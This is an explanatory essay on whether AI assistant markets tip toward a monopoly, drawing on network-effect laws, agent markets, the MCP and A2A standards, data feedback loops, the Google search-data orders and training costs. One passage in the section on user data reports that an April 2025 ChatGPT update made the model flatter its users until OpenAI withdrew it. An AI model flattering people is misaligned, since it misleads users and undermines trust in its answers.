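Schmalensee argues that economists drew too many lessons from durable purchases, such as video recorders, where a buyer who picks the losing format is stuck with it. People who use an online service can usually leave it easily or use a second one alongside it, which is called multi-homing. He used two video-calling services himself and had no reason to care which would become more popular. He therefore thinks lock-in is much less likely in markets for online services, especially where people can use more than one.

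This argument seems to depend mostly on multi-homing. Users in the two-firm contest can switch freely every month, yet they still converge on one network if β is above 1, because nobody wants to be alone on the other. Easy switching mainly makes a winner easier to replace. A challenger doesn't have to wait for people's equipment to wear out, and once it has won over enough users, the same feedback works in its favour.

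### What the laws leave out

The shape of the law clearly matters, since a market can tip merely by growing under Metcalfe's law but not under *N* log *N*. Neither law, however, gives the size of *k*, *a* or μ. Metcalfe pointed out in 2006 that nobody, including his critics, had tried to estimate *a*, the value of a connection. The revenue studies since then haven't estimated it either, because they measure what firms earn.

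Researchers could estimate μ from how users respond to prices. Suppose two equally large networks charge the same, and one cuts its monthly price by $1. If 62 percent of users choose the cheaper network before its growth affects anyone's choice, μ is $2.

They could then ask how much more users would pay for a network twice the size. If the answer is 69 cents a month, then under *N* log *N*, *k* is $1, β is 0.5 and the market will not tip at any size. Under Metcalfe's law, the same answer means that the next doubling will be worth $1.38 and the one after that $2.76. In that case the market is stable today but will tip by the time it has grown fourfold. A single survey can't show which forecast is right, because both laws fit it perfectly. Researchers would have to repeat the question after the networks had grown.

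## Do AI users gain from one another?

A telephone network with one subscriber is useless, but an AI assistant with one user could still translate a letter or find the mistake in a spreadsheet. If a million more people signed up, the translation would be no better. For someone who uses an assistant this way, *a* and *k*, the amounts that measure what additional users are worth in the two-firm contest, are both about zero. None of the laws then gives a popular assistant an advantage over an unpopular one. (Any gain from a data feedback loop is a separate matter.)

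The Harvard Business School AI Institute, formerly D3, describes generative AI tools as aids for individuals that form no connections between users. Its article *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* summarises *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper by Andrea Asoni, Matteo Foschi and Oliver Latham of the consultancy Charles River Associates and Chiara Farronato of Harvard. They contrast "single-sided" AI tools with the social networks and search engines of the 2000s, but don't measure what users gain from one another. Farronato advises Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Those firms would presumably welcome evidence of competition, but anyone can check the products to see whether they connect users.

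People do learn tricks from colleagues, but a good prompt for one assistant usually works in another. Other users can also make a service worse. Microsoft offers its free Copilot assistant only while it has spare capacity, so a rush of requests can leave less for everyone. Asoni and colleagues also warn that this may change, because firms could build their models into platforms that do connect users.

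### Group chats and shared projects

Two firms tried to connect their users in late 2025. Microsoft (2025) launched Copilot Groups in October for up to 32 people, and anyone with a link could join. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) followed in November with chats for up to 20. OpenAI's usage limits applied to ChatGPT's replies but not to messages between people. Everyone in a chat had to log in to ChatGPT, including people who normally used a rival. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT's users might bring in many friends who didn't yet use it.

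Neither feature lasted a year. From July 9, 2026, nobody could start or join a ChatGPT group chat, and existing chats were to become read-only. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives simplicity as the reason. In August, Microsoft began turning its group chats into one-to-one conversations with Copilot. Neither firm gave usage figures when it closed the feature. A firm would probably keep a feature that was bringing in many new customers, so the network effect was presumably weak. But the features may simply have been badly designed, and OpenAI still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

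ChatGPT still offers shared projects, which are collections of chats, files and instructions that it can draw on when it answers any member. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a project's owner can add up to 5 collaborators on the free plan and up to 100 on the most expensive personal plans. Anyone who joins needs a ChatGPT account, but a Claude user can open one for free and keep using Claude for everything else. Members who leave can take copies of their own chats but lose access to everyone else's, which is a switching cost.

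In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI added shared documents and slides to ChatGPT, which let collaborators work on the same document, each with their own ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe how to export slides to PowerPoint or Google Slides, so a colleague who uses another assistant can still work on the result. OpenAI also released a version of ChatGPT that runs inside Microsoft Word, so co-authors can edit the same file with different assistants.

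These features create direct network effects, but only within small groups. A ten-person team gains if all ten use ChatGPT, but another million users matter to the team only if it later wants to work with one of them. In lecture slides on network effects, Hagiu argues that a product is easier to displace if people use it only with people they already know, because they can arrange to switch together. He cites Zoom, the video-calling service, as a product whose users can easily coordinate. Buyers and sellers on Craigslist, an American classified-ads site, are mostly strangers and cannot coordinate this way. A team that shares ChatGPT projects is much more like a group of Zoom users, so different teams can settle on different assistants.

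An assistant can also join a network that people already use. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) made Copilot available in the chats, channels and meetings of Teams, its workplace messaging service. The network effect belongs to Teams, and Copilot benefits from access to it. The owner of a messaging service might not give rival assistants the same access.

### Agents that deal with other people's agents

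Agents could connect people who never speak to each other. One person's agent might buy a bicycle from another person's agent, or find a time when six people can meet. But OpenAI's new "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, can exchange text messages only with their owners.

In December 2025, Anthropic tested a market run by AI agents. Its Claude model interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

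These people gained from one another's presence, since nobody can buy a snowboard unless someone is selling one. But the gain depended on how many people had goods in this market, so Claude's millions of other users added nothing to it. Most links went unused even in a market this small. Among the 69 participants, at most 186 of the 2,346 possible pairs, or 8 percent, made a deal.

All the agents ran on Claude models, so the test doesn't show whether a rival's agent could have taken part. There is some reason to think it could, because the agents bargained in ordinary language without a special protocol. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some participants a weaker model. Across all four, the stronger model got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Someone with a weak agent is therefore worse off when other people get better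 ones, which is a reason to buy the best agent available, even if it isn't the most popular.

Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents, is a larger example. Its agents run on models from different firms, so a person doesn't need a particular provider to take part. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the site's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 115,031 comments. Even if every comment had connected a different pair of agents, only 0.6 percent of the nearly 19 million possible pairs would have been in contact. In fact, 93.5 percent of the comments received no reply. A few days on an experimental site are weak evidence about agents that handle real business, but limited human attention can't explain why so many possible links went unused.

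For business use, an open standard called Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different suppliers work together. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and send that agent tasks. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. IBM's protocol merged into A2A that August.

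The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, now support the A2A standard. Huawei's phone assistant uses it to hand tasks to agents inside apps, and Google Cloud and PayPal are building a payment system on it. The foundation, which promotes the standard, gives no figures for how many tasks agents exchange, so it is unclear how much A2A is routinely used. But where it works as intended, a small supplier's customers can reach a large supplier's agents.

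### What it costs for every agent to message every other

AI agents may weaken one of the main objections to Metcalfe's law, that people have time for only a few contacts, because software can keep up with thousands. But every message takes computation to write and to read. If writing and reading a message together cost a tenth of a cent, and every agent sends one message to every other agent, the total cost grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

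| Agents | Messages | Total cost | Cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | $0.09 | $0.01 |
| 100 | 9,900 | $9.90 | $0.10 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | $999 | $1.00 |
| 10,000 | 99,990,000 | $99,990 | $10.00 |

If the 1,000 agents did this every hour, they would spend about $24,000 a day. Ten times as many agents would cost about a hundred times as much.

This doesn't refute Metcalfe's law by itself, because value also grows with the square under the law. If every message were worth two tenths of a cent, each would be worth twice its cost, and the total gain would grow with the square. The result changes if some contacts are worth more than others. Suppose, as in Odlyzko and Tilly's argument, that a message to an agent's best contact is worth 10 cents, one to the second-best 5 cents, and one to the *k*-th best 10/*k* cents. A message to the hundredth contact is then worth what it costs, and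 messages to lower-ranked contacts lose money. An agent that writes only to its best 100 contacts gets about 52 cents of value for 10 cents. If it writes to all 999, it gets 75 cents of value for $1.00.

So the agents would stop at about 100 contacts each, however large the network became. Once each agent's best contacts had joined, total value would grow only in proportion to the number of agents, as in Sarnoff's law. Cheaper computation would raise the limit. If the cost of a message fell by 80 percent, about 500 contacts would be worthwhile. People's limits, by contrast, don't depend on the price of chips. Agents may well use more of their possible links than people do, but they would need a reason to use nearly all of them.

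Cost is a much bigger problem for Reed's law. If one message to a group cost only a tenth of a cent, thirty agents would spend over $1 million to send one to every group they could form, and forty agents would spend about $1.1 billion. The limit Reed saw on users' total spending still applies when software sends the messages, because someone has to pay for them.

It is also unclear what *N* should count. If 100 people have one agent each, there are 4,950 possible pairs of agents. If each person runs ten copies of their agent, there are 499,500, and Metcalfe's law implies that the network is worth about a hundred times as much. Yet the 100 people have nothing more to sell than before. The number of people or firms with something to offer is probably a better measure of the network's size than the number of agents.

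An agent also has to find its best contacts without writing to everyone. A searchable directory makes this easy, but it gives whoever runs it some control over which agents get business.

### Apps and connectors

An assistant is more useful if it can read a calendar, search a company's files or order groceries. Each of these tasks needs a connector, software that links the assistant to another program. Connectors are complements, so they can produce an indirect network effect. According to Boston University's summary of a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Hagiu and Wright saw potential for ChatGPT in "cross-side" network effects, which arise between different groups such as users and app makers. They thought it probably couldn't rely on learning from user data to become dominant.

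The effect favours a large assistant most when every assistant needs its own connectors. Suppose a connector costs $10,000 to build and earns the app's owner $1 per user. If 60,000 of the app's users have the largest assistant and 4,000 have a small one, the owner will build a connector only for the largest. The small assistant then becomes less useful and may lose more users.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, removes most of this advantage. An app's owner sets up an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools, such as one for saving a file, and the information each tool needs. An assistant's software fetches the list. The AI model picks a tool and fills in the details, and the server carries out the request and returns the result. The same server works with any assistant that supports the protocol, so in the example one connector now reaches all 64,000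 users.

Linking 1,000 apps to five assistants would take 5,000 separate connectors without a standard protocol. If all five assistants support the same protocol, it takes 1,000 servers, one for each app. Adding a sixth assistant would then require only that it support the protocol, rather than 1,000 new connectors.

Rival firms have widely adopted the Model Context Protocol standard. In December 2025 the project's blog listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its software kits then had over 97 million downloads a month. By July 2026 the figure had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). There are fewer developers than downloads, because automated systems often fetch the same software repeatedly. But Anthropic also reports that millions of people use the connectors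 in Claude's directory every day.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to retire custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. These are complements that work only with ChatGPT. Their creators will be able to move them to plugins, which can combine instructions with connected apps. Some plugins already use MCP to start a task when something changes in another app.

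### Who governs the shared standard

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. A2A joined the foundation in August 2026. The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project controls its own technical direction.

For MCP, that control lies with core maintainers, experienced contributors who decide which proposed changes to accept. Most of them ran the project before it was donated, so the donation changed the protocol's ownership more than its technical leadership. According to the Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026), they now plan two releases a year, in March and September, and publish the deadlines in advance. Fixed dates make it harder for one firm to prepare for changes that its rivals don't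 know about.

Competitors have also extended the standard together. In January 2026 the foundation released MCP Apps, an extension that lets connectors show interactive panels inside a conversation. The Agentic AI Foundation credits OpenAI and Anthropic with developing it jointly. INET had urged policymakers in its 2024 summary to encourage common standards to protect against lock-in, and the firms adopted this one before any law required it.

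Each new MCP server makes every compatible assistant more useful, so a network of connectors can grow very large without favouring any one assistant. The difference in value between a large assistant and a small one stays about the same, as it does under full interconnection in the two-firm contest. It is unclear whether the firms will keep cooperating if one of them gets most of the users.

### Ranking, payment and access

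An open protocol lets a connector work with an assistant, but doesn't guarantee that users will find the connector. The MCP project counted 10,000 active servers in December 2025, while Claude's directory listed just over 950 in July 2026. Many of the others are presumably private or duplicates, but an app's owner still depends on Anthropic for a place in the directory. OpenAI likewise decides how to rank plugins in ChatGPT, and since August 2026 it has favoured those that people keep using after installing them. That seems good for users, but probably makes things harder for new plugins, which have no record of use.

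Handling payments gives a platform more control. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which began to reach American subscribers in November 2026. A subscriber's agent finds a product, and the subscriber approves the purchase with a card saved in ChatGPT. In the same week, OpenAI opened Business Hub, where firms can connect their product lists and some American firms can publish an agent that answers customers' questions. If shops and shoppers attract each other to ChatGPT, they create an indirect network effect that a shared protocol doesn't remove. Any such effect is still small, since only subscribers to the expensive Pro plans can use the wallet and some websites may not accept purchases by agents.

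OpenAI also lets people sign in to other products with a ChatGPT account. In a limited trial, some paying subscribers can use their monthly ChatGPT allowance to run AI features in other companies' apps. This could attract developers, who would no longer have to pay for the computation themselves. More apps would then make the subscription more valuable, and subscribers would lose that benefit if they switched to a rival assistant.

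These are better reasons to expect concentration than the number of links between agents. But a shop can usually send the same product list to several assistants at little cost, so shoppers may find the same goods on a smaller assistant.

The assistants could still have power over the shops. Suppose three assistants each have a third of all shoppers, and no shopper uses more than one. A shop that refuses to pay one assistant's fee loses access to a third of its possible customers, so each assistant can charge a high fee even though none is close to winning the whole market. If most shoppers used two assistants, the shop could refuse one and still reach most of its customers through the others.

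## Does more use make an AI model better?

Most people who use an assistant never share a project or send an agent to trade for them, so they gain nothing from links with other users. But the data feedback loop could affect all of them. If every conversation helps the firm improve later answers, even someone who uses an assistant alone has a reason to choose the most popular one.

The loop depends on the firm's logs of what people asked, what answer they got and what they did next, such as copying the answer or asking again. The firm trains its model on the useful part of the logs. If the model improves and attracts more users, their use produces more logs.

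The loop can break at any of these points. For example, a user who believed a wrong answer leaves much the same log as one who got a right answer. The loop also breaks if people don't notice that the model has improved. In 2023 Hopkins, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Who will provide AI to the world?* that the loop can concentrate a market only if models learn from their users and improve fast enough to keep attracting more. They thought the models of the time didn't yet meet these conditions. Developers were updating ChatGPT and Google's Bard every few weeks, and may have avoided letting the models learn from users in real time because pranksters could have taught them to write racist text.

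### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

One correction can lead to two kinds of learning. If you tell an assistant that it mistranslated a Portuguese idiom, the firm can use the correction to train the model that serves everyone, which Hagiu and Wright call across-user learning. The assistant can also store a note that you prefer Brazilian usage. This is within-user learning, and it helps only you.

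*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models competition between an incumbent with a lot of data and an entrant with less. In the model, the firm that creates more value for users wins, counting what it will learn from them later, even if it starts with less data. An entrant with more left to learn has more to gain from each new customer, so it will accept low or even negative prices to win customers.

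The result changes if it is hard to switch products. Buyers then have to guess which product will improve most, and if they all expect the incumbent to keep its customers, they may stay with it even though the entrant would serve them better. Within-user learning can itself make switching hard, so the two kinds of learning together are more likely to lock in customers than across-user learning alone.

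In the model, the best firm still wins and keeps winning, and as its rivals fall behind it can offer customers a worse deal. But the loop protects a leader less than an ordinary network effect does. Hagiu and Wright point out that users rarely understand how other people's data improve a product, so they mostly compare products as they are today. The leader also has to keep cleaning data and retraining. By contrast, Hagiu and Wright recall Scott Cook, a co-founder of the software company Intuit, saying that products with regular network effects "get better while I sleep".

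### Diminishing returns to data

Researchers often find that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of data:

error = *c* × *D*^(−α)

*D* is the amount of data, *c* is a constant and α determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. If α is 0.1, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, a cut of about 7 percent. Halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data.

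The value of 0.1 is only illustrative, but it is close to some measured exponents. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports an exponent of about 0.095 for a language model's error in predicting the next piece of text. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) gives exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 for translation, language, images and speech. In that range, doubling the data cuts the error by between 5 and 22 percent. Some error remains however much data a firm has, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimates an exponent of 0.28 for only the part that more data can remove.

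All three studies used ordinary training data. A record of a user rejecting an answer may improve a model more or less than a page of text does, so the exponents are a rough guide to the value of user data.

With α at 0.1, a firm with 60 percent of users has 50 percent more data than its only rival and makes about 4 percent fewer mistakes. If the rival gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, the leader gets 9.6 wrong. If both firms' data then grows a thousandfold, the rival gets about 5.0 wrong and the leader 4.8. The leader still makes about 4 percent fewer mistakes, but the gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.2 wrong answers in 100.

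The two-firm contest shows what this does to tipping. Let *E* be what the remaining mistakes cost each user per month, in dollars, when the firms split the market evenly. If one firm's share rises to one half plus a small amount *x*, its data grow by a fraction 2*x* and its mistakes cost each user about 2α*xE* less. The rival's cost each user about 2α*xE* more. The leader's product is therefore worth 4α*Ex* more. Near an even split, each extra dollar of value raises its share by 1/(4μ), where μ again measures how much tastes differ, so next month's lead is

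*x* × α*E*/μ

A small lead grows only if α*E* is larger than μ. In the table below, α is 0.1, μ is $2, and mistakes cost each user $30 a month when the market has a million users.

| Users in the market | Monthly cost of mistakes per user | A small lead is multiplied each month by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $30.00 | 1.50 |
| 10 million | $23.83 | 1.19 |
| 100 million | $18.93 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | $15.04 | 0.75 |

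Small leads stop growing once the market reaches about 58 million users. Under Metcalfe's law, the last column would rise tenfold with every row, and under *N* log *N* it would stay the same. Unlike a network effect that follows Metcalfe's law, a data feedback loop with diminishing returns therefore weakens as the market grows, so it is most likely to tip a market while that market is small.

A firm that wins early may still keep its position. At 100 million users, a leader with more than about 90 percent of the market would keep gaining share, because its rival would have so little data. At a billion users, it would need about 99.9 percent. The formula overstates this danger because it counts only what a firm learns from its own current users. But it could understate the danger if people start to trust AI with more important work. Each mistake would then do them more harm, and *E* might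 rise even while the error rate fell.

Small firms can sometimes avoid the problem. Hagiu and Wright observe that a few big farms, hospitals or law firms may supply all the data a specialised product needs.

### What search engines learn from clicks

Search engines have used a data feedback loop for much longer than AI assistants have. When most people skip the first result for a query and click the third, the engine can move the third one up. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says that there are few studies of data network effects and that they provide little evidence. But researchers have studied search more closely than most products.

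Google has far more data than its rivals. In his 2024 opinion in the American government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta found that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the data Google collects in 13 months, which means Google collects about 16 times as much in the same period. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, that advantage would give Google about 24 percent fewer errors if the two engines were otherwise equal.

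The advantage of more user data seems to lie in unusual searches. Tobias Klein and three colleagues studied a small search engine in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2022). When the engine had enough data on a query, its results were about as good as Google's, and the overall difference in quality came from less popular searches. They confirmed the pattern in an experiment that kept the engine's algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of data.

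Additional searches can do little to improve an engine's results for common queries and still greatly improve its results for rare ones. If people type a query once in every 100 million searches, an engine that has handled 16 billion searches has received it 160 times, while an engine that has handled 1 billion has received it 10 times. For a query as common as "weather", both have more clicks than they can use.

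Data about individual users can help a system learn faster. In *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), Maximilian Schäfer and Geza Sapi used data from Yahoo and found that results for a query improved as more people searched for it, and improved faster when the search engine had more data about those people.

Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker were more sceptical in *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017). After European regulators pressed search engines to keep personal search records for less time, Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to three, and Microsoft from 18 months to six. Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that results became less accurate. This suggests that old personal records add little to accuracy, but it doesn't show what would happen to an engine that lost most of its new searches.

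People may also stay with Google for reasons unrelated to its data. Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), a field experiment with American desktop users. When Google users had to make an active choice between search engines, Bing's market share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Other participants accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, after which 33 percent preferred to keep it. When the researchers changed the default to Bing, many people never changed it back.

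Some people prefer Google because they have never given Bing a proper try, and others don't pay attention to which engine they are using. Allcott and colleagues estimated that correcting beliefs and removing obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points. They also used Microsoft's search logs to estimate the effect of giving Bing Google's click data, which would be a huge increase in data. Across all searches, the share that lead to a click would rise by only about a percentage point, with a limited effect on market shares.

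### Orders to share Google's data

Courts and regulators have nevertheless treated data as an important part of Google's position. Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with "qualified competitors". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, the data include which links people click and how long they hover over links. The court called this kind of data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage" and concluded that Google had gained some of the data through its illegal conduct.

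The order could matter for AI firms too. Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google objects to sharing data with generative AI companies such as OpenAI. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Perplexity among Google's competitors, but only for rules about where staff overseeing the order may work next. Each firm would still have to qualify before receiving any data.

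Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing in the meantime. He refused in May because the request was premature. According to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*, the licence terms, privacy safeguards and list of recipients were still unsettled, and Google may ask again. In July, the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost reports in *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

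The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, worries that Mehta cut back the government's proposals so much that the data sharing may achieve little. It also points out that Google's index of web pages appears to be at least ten times as large as its nearest rival's, which matters because click data are not much use to a search engine that hasn't indexed the page people want.

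The European Union went further in July 2026, when it adopted binding rules that make Google share anonymised search data with rival engines and with AI chatbots that can search the web, as Southern reported in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (2026). According to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026), recipients get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, and Google failed to have more than 90 percent of unique queries removed from the data. If Klein and colleagues are right, unique queries are the ones a small engine most needs. They also carry the greatest privacy risk, because a query that combines a name with an illness can identify someone even after the engine has deleted the account number.

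Hagiu and Wright warn that data sharing could also give a challenger less reason to fight for customers, because it expects to receive the leader's data anyway. In their model, data sharing may leave customers better or worse off. Privacy rules can also backfire. A rule that makes customer data harder to collect slows down an entrant but does little harm to an incumbent that has already learned what it needs.

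### Whether AI leaders still need user data

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of a natural monopoly. Narechania, quoted by Goldstein and Salib, describes a data feedback loop in which the first product on the market gets recent and relevant data from real customers before any competitor does. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) similarly argues that market power comes more from controlling how new data arise than from owning a large stock of data. A challenger that buys an archive of old conversations still can't buy the ones a rival's customers will have next week.

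Goldstein and Salib reply that the leading firms no longer improve their models mainly in this way. Until late 2024, progress came mostly from training on more human-written text. Firms now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Engineers build a virtual environment, such as a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Progress depends on how many good environments the engineers can build. "User data is, to a first approximation, irrelevant," Goldstein and Salib write. They note that Narechania and Sitaraman were writing before this change.

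Goldstein and Salib add that too much user data can do harm, and cite an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained afterwards that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode supports their warning, but it also shows that one of the largest providers was training on its users' reactions several months after the supposed change.

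Their reply works best for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. No automatic test can determine whether a condolence letter strikes the right tone, so a firm needs people's judgements, which it could get from its users or from paid experts. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might become important again as firms train models for more kinds of work. They imagine an AI that learns to be an electrician by watching video and directing a person's hands, but doubt whether that person would count as a user. Their doubt is reasonable, because any firm with enough money can hire electricians, so the advantage would come more from money than from having many customers.

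Engineers can also use user data to decide which environments to build, even if the model never trains on a conversation. They don't need a large customer base to find common problems. A random sample of 10,000 conversations usually measures the failure rate to within about one percentage point, whether the firm has a million users or a billion. A larger customer base does help with rare problems, as it does in search. If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, a firm with a billion conversations a day sees it 100 times a day, while a firm with 10 million sees it once.

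### Coding assistants that learn from acceptance

A coding assistant can collect a much clearer signal than a thumbs-up. As a programmer types, the assistant suggests the next few lines, and the programmer either accepts them or keeps typing. Cursor, which makes a code editor, described in a September 2025 blog post how it uses these decisions to train the model behind its suggestions.

To train a model that makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent, Cursor gives this example of a reward scheme: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

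0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so the model learns to make no suggestion when *p* is lower. Cursor reported that its new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28 percent more often.

Cursor released a new version to users, collected their reactions and could train on them within about two hours. This is reinforcement learning with the firm's own customers as the environment, so Goldstein and Salib's contrast between reinforcement learning and user data does not hold here. Old logs are a poor substitute because the method requires reactions to what the current model suggests.

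Even so, the effect on competition is probably modest. Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours. A rival with a tenth as many requests would take 20 hours to collect the same number. It would improve more slowly, but a delay of less than a day per round isn't enough to shut it out. Cursor itself grew while competing with GitHub Copilot, which had started earlier and had the backing of Microsoft, GitHub's owner. The gain is also specific to one product, since knowing when to interrupt a programmer doesn't obviously help a model write a legal brief.

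In March 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on the prompts, suggestions and code of individual Copilot users unless they opted out. Anthropic had begun asking people on its consumer plans in August 2025 to let it train on their chats, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. By then, OpenAI was already training on consumer conversations unless users opted out.

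User data probably have some value to firms, which know that many customers dislike these policies and would have little reason to annoy them for worthless data. But the policies don't show how much the data improve a model. A firm might collect conversations mainly to detect misuse, or in case they become more valuable later.

The policies also exempt many of the highest-paying customers. GitHub exempted its business plans from the 2026 change, and Anthropic and OpenAI said they did not, by default, train on data from business customers or their APIs. A provider that signs up a thousand new companies on those terms gets more revenue, but no more conversations to train on unless the companies agree to share them.

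## Training costs and the speed of imitation

Business customers who keep their data private still help a provider pay for its next model. If training costs $1 billion, a firm with 10 million customers has to recover $100 from each, and a firm with 1 million has to recover $1,000. The larger firm's advantage can concentrate a market even if no customer benefits from the presence of others.

### When one firm is cheaper than two

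A firm has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it produces more. A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing *Q* units, the condition for two firms is

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 0.2 cents per request to run, and customers send a trillion requests. One firm could answer them all for $3 billion, or 0.3 cents each. Two firms with half the requests each would spend $4 billion in total, or 0.4 cents per request. If they split the market 60/40, the leader's average cost is 0.37 cents and the rival's is 0.45 cents. At a price of 0.4 cents, the leader makes a profit and the rival loses money.

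With costs like these, the condition holds however cheap training is, because two firms would each have to pay for it. The size of the saving therefore matters more than whether there is one. In the example, a single firm saves a quarter of the total. If customers sent 100 trillion requests, it would spend $201 billion and two firms would spend $202 billion, a saving of only 0.5 percent.

Goldstein and Salib use the example of a ping-pong ball factory to explain why a second firm might stay out of a market. If one factory can make all the balls the world wants, a second would force the price down to the cost of making one more ball, and neither owner would recover the cost of the building. But this result depends on buyers seeing no difference between the products. If tastes differ, each firm can charge more than its running costs.

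The logit formula from the two-firm contest shows how many firms can survive. If *n* equally good firms each choose their most profitable price, they charge μ*n*/(*n* − 1) above the monthly cost of serving a user. If they split *N* users equally, each firm has μ*N*/(*n* − 1) a month to spend on training. The table below sets μ at $2 and assumes no network effects.

| Yearly training cost per firm | Users in the market | Firms that can cover it |
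|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100 million | 3 |
| $3 billion | 100 million | 1 |
| $3 billion | 300 million | 3 |
| $3 billion | 1 billion | 9 |

Rising training costs can turn a market of three firms into a monopoly, but if demand grows, the market can support three firms again.

### Why there might be room for only a few firms

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the paper behind INET's summary, divides a provider's costs into three parts. The provider pays once to train a general model, again to adapt it to each use, and a small amount for every request. Spending on computation for leading models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. The computation to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and at that rate of growth a leading model would cost a trillion dollars about eight years later. Korinek and Vipra point out that training costs can't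 grow faster than the whole economy for ever.

They also argue that chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. Researchers like to work with plenty of computing power and good colleagues, so a new firm has to pay extra to hire them away from the leaders. Website owners have begun to stop AI firms from collecting their data, and 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawler. A firm can generate artificial training data instead, but that takes more computation.

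Korinek and Vipra concluded that the number of firms a market of a given size can support was "shrinking fast", but they didn't know whether the market would grow quickly enough to compensate. They had been more confident in an earlier version of the paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. When they circulated that version, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced a better model than the original GPT-4.

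Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar argument about entry. Because computation and good data cost so much, they expect only one or a few general models for each broad use, such as writing text or generating images. They acknowledge that answering millions of requests takes substantial resources, even though each one is cheap. These running costs matter more now that agents use so much more text per task, because as they rise, the saving from having a single firm becomes a smaller share of the total cost.

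Narechania and Sitaraman didn't expect open-weight models to solve the problem. They thought these models might "quickly fall behind" those that large technology companies build into their other products. Developers of open-weight models also still need chips and cloud computing from a few large suppliers, and some licences restrict use by big competitors.

### How fast the cost of imitation falls

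Goldstein and Salib reply that training the best model is expensive, but matching it a few months later is cheap. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $595 million in six months, $354 million in a year and $125 million in two years. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen this fast, the first railway company would soon have faced competitors with much lower costs.

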